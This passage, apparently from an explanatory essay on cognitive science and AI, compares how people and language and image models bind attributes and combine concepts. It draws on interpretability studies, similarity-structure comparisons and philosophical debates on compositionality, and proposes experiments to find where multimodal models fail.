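Swapping either set of tags almost always made the model swap the attributes, and swapping both restored the right answers. Random changes had little effect, so the tags must carry the binding. When the researchers made the two tags very similar, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent because the model could no longer distinguish the pairs.

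The tags don't depend on what they are attached to. If models relied only on tags, they would be no more likely to confuse two similar people than a person and a giraffe. That would clearly differ from conceptual combination, in which similarity affects how people match two concepts. This prediction is an inference from the mechanism, and Feng and Steinhardt did not test it.

### Longer lists

With more people in the text, the model's method becomes more complicated. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The model could find "tea" by its position in the fourth pair (the positional mechanism), by its link to the word "Tim" (the lexical mechanism), or by a direct pointer to "tea" found in an earlier step (the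 reflexive mechanism).

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the model's internal state from the end of this question into its run on the first text, just before the model retrieved its answer. With this change, each mechanism would give a different wrong answer.

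| Mechanism | What the copied state contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The word "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

The most detailed analysis used Gemma 2 2B with lists of 20 groups. The positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it determined only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many other answers came from groups near the correct one, which suggests that the model had only an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and partly made up for this.

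A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every answer the same probability. The researchers had altered the model's internal state, so these figures don't show how often models mix people up in ordinary text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the models' weakness in the middle of the list to human memory, since people also remember the first and last items best. But a person can look back at a written list, and the study didn't test people on the same questions, so we don't know whether the similar patterns have a similar cause.

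### Is the hat blue?

In these lists, the same sentence pattern always shows who loves what. People can also infer a combination that the grammar doesn't state directly. In "The blue color of this hat is lovely", "blue" modifies "color", but readers can infer that the hat is blue because the colour belongs to it. They can't infer the hat's colour from "The blue lamp near this hat is lovely", even though it has nearly the same words in the same order.

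Rodriguez, Wang and Pylkkanen (2024), in *Do Neural Language Models Compose Concepts the Way Humans Can?*, followed each sentence with "This blue hat". Forty people rated how natural the continuation was. For the models, the researchers measured how surprising "hat" was, adjusting for how surprising "This" was. An answer counted as correct if "hat" fitted better after the sentence that made the hat blue, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

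| | "The color of the blue hats" | "The hat is blue in color" | "The blue color of this hat" | "The hat is surely a lovely blue color" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.4% | 97.1% | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa | 100.0% | 94.0% | 19.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-2-large | 72.0% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 19.3% |

GPT-2 nearly matched people on three of the four sentence types, and RoBERTa did so on two. The researchers conclude that models and people may combine words differently. They suggest that GPT-2 has trouble tracking a combination over longer distances.

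The very low scores suggest that something besides binding errors also affected the results. A model that couldn't tell which object was blue would score about 50 per cent, but GPT-2-large scored 1.7 per cent on sentences that directly called the hat blue, so it must have consistently given "hat" a higher probability after the wrong sentence. It also scored far below the smaller GPT-2 model. The sentences in each pair differed in more than the hat's colour, and their wording may have affected the probability of "hat" for other reasons. All eight models in the study belong to older families, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

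### Why would a koala lover eat eucalyptus?

A language model can also carry over an association that the text gives it no reason to use. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) calls this semantic leakage. Given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o continued with "eucalyptus leaves". Told that someone likes yellow, a model may make that person a school bus driver. Even the literal meaning of an idiom, such as the colour in "gave him the green light", can influence what the model writes next.

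The paper compares these cases to the zebra that adds a pedestrian crossing to a picture. The koala example is close to attribute leakage, because the koala's food becomes the man's. The school bus example is different because nothing in the prompt drives a bus, so the job can't have been transferred from one thing to another. It comes from the model's association of yellow with buses.

Associations affect people too. People recognise a word faster after a related one, and someone asked to finish the sentence about koalas might also think of eucalyptus. Most people would probably reject it because they know humans don't eat it. But someone might choose it as a joke, or assume that the koalas were mentioned for a reason. Jönsson and Hampton's participants reasoned similarly about why a sentence would mention that penguins are flightless. To compare people with models fairly, we would have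 to give both the same prompts, including a control such as "He likes dogs", and measure how much mentioning koalas raises the share of answers that include eucalyptus.

### Do the errors have the same cause?

The case for a shared cause is strongest for pictures. When objects share features, both people and models have more trouble telling them apart, and both do better when they can deal with one object at a time. Any brain or neural network that uses the same features to represent several objects at once risks mixing them up. People and models could therefore make the same kind of error for the same general reason, even if they process pictures differently.

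People and models do seem to differ in some details of how they search. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were better at finding targets near the centre of the screen, where they had been looking, while the models did about equally well everywhere. People are also limited by time and attention in a way that image generators aren't. A generator processes the whole picture at every step and can still give a cup the red meant for an apple.

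For text, there is much less evidence of a shared cause. The tags explain how a model can bind Bob to Thailand, but these experiments don't show that people use anything similar. Semantic leakage resembles human association, but a person can notice that the first idea makes no sense and choose another. The blue hat study compared people and models directly, but it found more differences than similarities.

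Even for pictures, a direct comparison is missing. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could look at each display until they answered, so they were not under the conditions that produce illusory conjunctions. Wick proposes limiting viewing time to see whether people's results become more like the models'. Campbell's feature triplets would suit such an experiment. If the errors have a similar cause, people who glimpse a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle should report a yellow X more often than people who see three objects with no features in common, and models that answer without reasoning should do the same.

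## Would matching behaviour show that a model's concepts match human ones?

If people and models reported the same yellow X after seeing the same shapes, we would know that they had made the same error, but not whether they have similar concepts. How much we can learn from matching behaviour depends on which behaviour we compare and what we think a concept is.

### Five kinds of match

A model could match people in at least five ways:

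| Kind of match | What a test would compare |
|---|---|
| Answers | The model's usual interpretation of a phrase and people's most common one |
| Errors | The phrases that the model and people get wrong |
| Spread | The share of answers that goes to each interpretation |
| Similarity structure | Which things the model and people consider alike |
| Process | The steps that lead to an interpretation |

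Suppose 60 out of 100 people think a robin snake is a snake that eats robins, and the other 40 think it is a snake with a red breast. A model that always describes a snake that eats robins matches the most common human answer but not the split between the two answers. A model that gives the two answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time matches both. But if we asked everyone again, most people might repeat their own interpretation, while the model would often switch. We couldn't tell from either model's answers whether it compared the two concepts or tried out relations that "robin" often has.

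A match in process is the hardest kind to test. Inside a language model, researchers can swap the tags that link a name to a country, such as Bob to Thailand, but they can't do the same inside a person, so they have compared similarity structure more often.

### Do models and people find the same things alike?

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with people. The human data came from 12,340 people, who saw three things at a time and picked the odd one out. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 of the same things, for example whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car.

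From these answers, the researchers built a map for people and one for each model, with similar things close together. They then rotated, resized and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated:

R² = 1 − (squared distances left between the two maps) / (total variation in the human map)

The map from the best model, Qwen2.5 14B, explained only about half of the variation in the human map (R² = 0.49, where 1 would mean that the maps coincide). The models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, which supply many of the examples in conceptual combination research.

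The study also found that models with better reasoning scores did not always have more human-like maps. GPT-5.4, included for comparison, scored 90.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but its map was less human-like than those of some open models with much lower scores. The map from fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector and can't answer questions, matched the human one notably well.

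Training models to follow instructions made the largest difference. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.14 before this training and 0.46 after it. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that the training brings models' representations closer to human ones. But they built the maps from the models' answers, not their internal activity. A model without this training may represent lions and bears as similar but not respond to the text as a question. The higher score could therefore reflect better question answering rather than a change in concepts.

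Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared answers and similarity structure in the same experiment. They used 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang, half of them altered so that "bite the bullet", for example, became "eat the bullet". People and models rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic a sentence was. The distance between two sentences s and t is:

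d(s, t) = √Σ (rating of s − rating of t)²

The sum runs over the 40 questions. The researchers compared similarity structure by correlating the models' distances with people's. The second prompt added a request for a short justification and a requirement to use numbers from 1 to 10.

| | Answers, first prompt | Answers, second prompt | Similarity structure, first prompt | Similarity structure, second prompt |
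|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Most models matched people more closely in their answers than in their similarity structure. Bollepally and colleagues take this as a sign that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. Larger models did not consistently do better. From Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 4 31B, agreement with people on the similarity structure of emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31, although agreement on sarcasm improved.

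Part of the gap between answers and structure may come from the method. The researchers averaged the ratings within each category before comparing answers, which removes much of the noise, but they calculated distances between single sentences. The 211 participants rated about 32 sentences each, so each sentence had only about 28 raters. The paper also gives two ranges for the agreement between the structures of two groups of people, 0.95 to 1.00 and 0.75 to 0.85. If the lower range is right, GPT-4 is much closer to the human level than the higher range suggests.

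Llama shows that a model can also match people better on structure than on its answers. If a model rated every sentence two points funnier than people do, its ratings would be wrong but the distances between them would be right, because the two points cancel out when we subtract one rating from another. Something similar may have happened with Llama on the first prompt. A small change of wording then reduced its agreement on structure from 0.49 to 0.19, so the first figure is weak evidence of a stable set of concepts.

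### One average person or many people?

Both studies compare a model with the average person, but concepts vary from person to person. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether models can reproduce this variation. It simulated groups of people using ten models, each with seven billion parameters, for example by telling a model to be someone of a particular age, home town and occupation.

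In one task, each person or simulated person chose a colour for a word twice. The researchers measured how much the two choices differed (internal variation) and how much choices differed between people (population variation). For each word, they calculated:

diversity = |internal variation − population variation| / √2

Suppose that each person's two colours for "optimism" are 10 units apart, while different people's colours are 40 units apart. The diversity is then (40 − 10)/√2, or about 21. If both distances were 30, the diversity would be zero, because everyone would be choosing at random from the same range of colours. The measure therefore distinguishes people who each have their own idea of optimism from a model that just gives varied answers. People averaged 15.8 over 199 words, and no model scored as high.

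The other task was to judge, for example, whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that a group had more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most generative models scored lower and showed no increase for politicians. The people they simulated disagreed at least as often as real people but didn't fall into distinct groups, so their disagreements were probably noise.

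Five of the ten models had received alignment training, which uses human or AI preferences to make a model's answers more acceptable. They generally showed less diversity than matching models without it, by about 0.5 points on the colour measure and 0.08 on the probability of more than one concept. These reductions are small compared with the human scores. All ten models were also small by current standards.

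The same kind of training can bring a model closer to the average person. Studdiford and colleagues tested four models before and after direct preference optimisation, one of the alignment methods in Murthy and colleagues' diversity study, and the R² of all four rose. The diversity study did not include these models, so we can't be sure that one model would show both effects. But a model could plausibly come to match people's average concepts better while matching their variety worse. This matters for phrases like "homemade cat", where a model has to reproduce people's disagreement too.

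### Do concepts have to combine by rule?

All these comparisons assume that something like a prototype or a map of similarities can represent a concept. Some philosophers reject this. In 1996 Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that concepts can't be prototypes, because concepts must be compositional and prototypes are not. Hampton and Jönsson set out two of Fodor and Lepore's arguments and reply to them in *Typicality and Compositionality* (2012).

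One argument is that many complex concepts have no prototype. People understand "not a cat", but it has no typical example, and neither does "pink if it's square". The other argument is the pet fish problem. Fodor and Lepore take it to show that how well something fits a combined concept doesn't depend systematically on how well it fits the parts.

Osherson and Smith had made a similar point in 1982 with a shape halfway between a circle and a square. The shape is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better round square than a round circle. A formula that used only the shape's degrees of roundness, circularity and squareness would give both phrases the same score, because its circularity and squareness are equal.

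Fodor proposes instead that concepts are atoms, with no internal structure. Combining two of them leaves both unchanged, so "sports which are also games" means things that are both sports and games. Every sport which is also a game must therefore be a sport. This view also implies that people who call chess a game which is also a sport, but deny that it is a sport, have misjudged chess rather than formed an illogical concept.

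Hampton and Jönsson accept that prototypes are not strictly compositional. They think the content of a complex concept depends on general knowledge as well as on its parts and how they combine. The pet fish is then no longer a problem, because people know what pet fish are like. On "not a cat", they note that nobody claims every concept is a prototype. People might also use the cat prototype in reverse and look for things unlike it, since a theorem seems a better example of something that isn't a cat than a dog does. In a context such as choosing a pet, "not a cat" soon acquires typical properties of its own.

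They also deny that only strict composition can explain how people understand endless new phrases. A rule for merging prototypes can apply to its own results, so it can produce phrases of any length. It might also explain better than atoms do which phrases are hard to understand. People understand "Mary loves ice cream" immediately but not "Ice cream loves Mary", seemingly because of what they know about love and ice cream.

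The weakness of this position is that one could explain almost any result after the fact by appealing to general knowledge. Hampton and Jönsson acknowledge this, but point out that their approach still makes predictions that can fail, such as the overextension of borderline cases.

They also suggest why overextension seems wrong when someone points it out. People may combine the same two prototypes either by merging them or by keeping them separate and joining them with a logical "and". When people have only the form of a sentence to go on, they follow logic. For example, people told that something is a flug which is also a loki will agree that it is a flug, even if they don't know what either word means.

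Del Pinal (2015), in *The Semantic Architecture of the Faculty of Language*, defends a third position, that meanings combine strictly by rule but most words have a complex meaning. One part determines what the word applies to, and another part, which is more like a prototype, matters in certain combinations. He supports strict composition partly by arguing that if language could use non-compositional rules, children should go through stages of learning that they never seem to go through.

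The dispute affects which errors count against a model. If Hampton and Jönsson are right, a model that overextends "sports which are also games" is combining concepts as people do. If Fodor and Lepore are right, the same answers are evidence of how the model judges borderline cases but tell us little about its concepts. Either way, we should not conclude that a model lacks human-like concepts just because its answers depart from logic.

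Binding errors are different because every side accepts that the structure of a phrase helps determine its meaning, and the structure of "a red cube and a blue sphere" assigns red to the cube. General knowledge can fill in what a phrase leaves open, such as the colour of a peeled apple, but it can't justify drawing the cube blue, or drawing a yellow banana when someone asks for a blue one.

The two ways of combining prototypes also suggest a test, though Hampton and Jönsson did not propose it for AI. A human-like model should reliably classify a flug that is also a loki as a flug, but should still sometimes overextend familiar categories, such as sports and games. A model that overextended both made-up and familiar categories would be bad at logic in general, which is not the human pattern.

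### What is word meaning for?

Lake and Murphy set a broader standard. They see a word's meaning as a link to what a person knows about the world, and they list five things it must allow people to do:

- describe what they perceive, and understand such descriptions
- choose words that express their goals
- follow instructions
- produce and understand new combinations of concepts
- change their beliefs because of what someone tells them

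By this standard, matching similarity structure isn't enough. Someone could know exactly how similar sheep are to goats and cows and still be unable to recognise a sheep, so fastText's good score is weak evidence that it has concepts.

Their own tests covered systems from 2020 or earlier. One system recognised ordinary umbrellas perfectly, but when shown animals sheltering under leaves and flowers, it typically ranked "umbrella" 181st out of 1,000 possible labels. The language model BERT completed "Squirrels are" with "mammals" but "A squirrel is a" with "bird". Across 31 animals, its singular and plural answers were inconsistent about half the time. In another study they describe, a simulated agent was trained to walk to targets in every direction except the south-west, and it never reached a target there.

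These results no longer describe the best systems. Current models can answer questions about pictures, and GPT-6 Astra can turn a description into a program that draws it, so perception and instructions are no longer obvious gaps. But no published study seems to have tested a current agent on all five abilities, and two of them are still hard to judge.

Lake and Murphy discuss choosing words to express goals. An AI agent can plan what to write to complete a task, but a user normally sets the task. Whether the agent has goals in their sense depends partly on whether a goal has to come from the speaker.

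The other is changing beliefs. A model given the information that Bob lives in Thailand can use it for the rest of the text. But this doesn't change the model's weights, so the information won't be available in a new conversation unless a memory system supplies it or developers train the model again. A person who learns that dolphins are mammals usually keeps that belief and applies it elsewhere.

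Lake and Murphy thought that connecting language to vision was a promising route to more human-like meaning. Studdiford and colleagues found that the similarity structure of models trained on pictures as well as text was no more human-like than that of text-only models, and somewhat less so after accounting for other differences. But only a few of their models were trained on pictures, and Lake and Murphy think a theory of word meaning must explain more than similarity.

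### Is the fault in the concept or in the connection?

A system can also have a concept and fail to use it. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Illusory conjunctions are errors of performance, since people get the colours right when they can look for longer.

Image systems may have a similar problem. Many now join a language model to a separate image component, and errors often disappear when the language model rewrites the prompt or draws the picture with code. *GIR-Bench* (2025), a test of image generation that requires reasoning, describes cases where the model correctly worked out what the prompt referred to but the image component didn't receive or follow the answer. *GIR-Bench* attributes these failures to the narrow connection between the two components in systems such as BAGEL and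 Qwen-Image, and to training data that pairs finished pictures with captions but omits the steps from instruction to picture.

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested nine models that produce both text and images on questions they could answer in either form, and found a persistent gap between the two kinds of answer. This gap doesn't show where the fault lies, because drawing an answer can be harder than writing one, even for someone who understands the question perfectly. For example, many people know how a bear differs from a panda but couldn't draw the difference.

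The argument from competence faces good objections. When a language model rewrites "a peeled apple" as "an apple without its skin, showing white flesh", it has already combined the concepts. The image component then only has to draw what the words describe, so its success doesn't show that it could have combined "peeled" and "apple" itself. Drawing by code replaces the image component altogether. The argument could also be used to excuse any error, since some connection can always be blamed. If meaning has to guide action, as Lake and Murphy argue, knowledge that doesn't affect the picture isn't doing what a concept should.

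Lake and Murphy's standard doesn't fully support this reply. They say that a model needs no camera or hands to be a possible theory of human meaning, as long as its representations would work once connected to them. The question is then whether a better connection would be enough, which an experiment could test.

Researchers could take an open model that both writes and draws, and select peeled fruits and vegetables that it draws in the wrong colour. They would first check that the model can draw a white apple when the prompt explicitly asks for one, to rule out a simple lack of drawing skill. They would then ask it in words what colour a peeled apple is. Finally, they would train a classifier on prompts such as "a red apple" and "a white apple" to read the colour from the vectors that the language component sends to the image component, and apply it to "a peeled apple". If the picture shows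 a red apple, the other results would locate the fault:

| Where the fault lies | Answer in words | Colour in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The combined concept | Red | Red |
| The connection | White | Red or unclear |
| The image component | White | White |

Peeled carrots, which stay orange, would again be a useful control. The classifier might also detect information that the image component can't use, as may have happened with CLIP's captions. To check this, the researchers could shift the vectors in the direction that the classifier associates with white. If the apple then turned white, that would mean the image component could use the information but had not received it.

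Researchers could compare a closed model's errors in words and pictures without access to its internals. Suppose that a model is right about 90 per cent of the phrases in words and 60 per cent in pictures. If every phrase it gets wrong in words is also wrong in pictures, its two answers are both right or both wrong for 70 per cent of the phrases, compared with 58 per cent expected by chance. Error consistency, κ, is then 0.29, the highest value possible with these accuracies. A κ near this limit would suggest that both kinds of answer draw on the same faulty concepts, although unfamiliar words could also cause errors in both. A κ near zero would suggest that the additional errors in pictures arise when the model turns concepts into pictures.

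The two explanations also lead to different predictions about training, although a sceptic might still say that a system with a bad connection lacks the concept as a whole. Researchers could keep the language and image components fixed and train only the connection, using the colours of fruits and vegetables. If the connection was the problem, the model should also improve on combinations unrelated to colour, for example by drawing wooden spoons larger than metal ones. If it lacked the concepts, the improvement should be mostly limited to combinations similar to the training examples.
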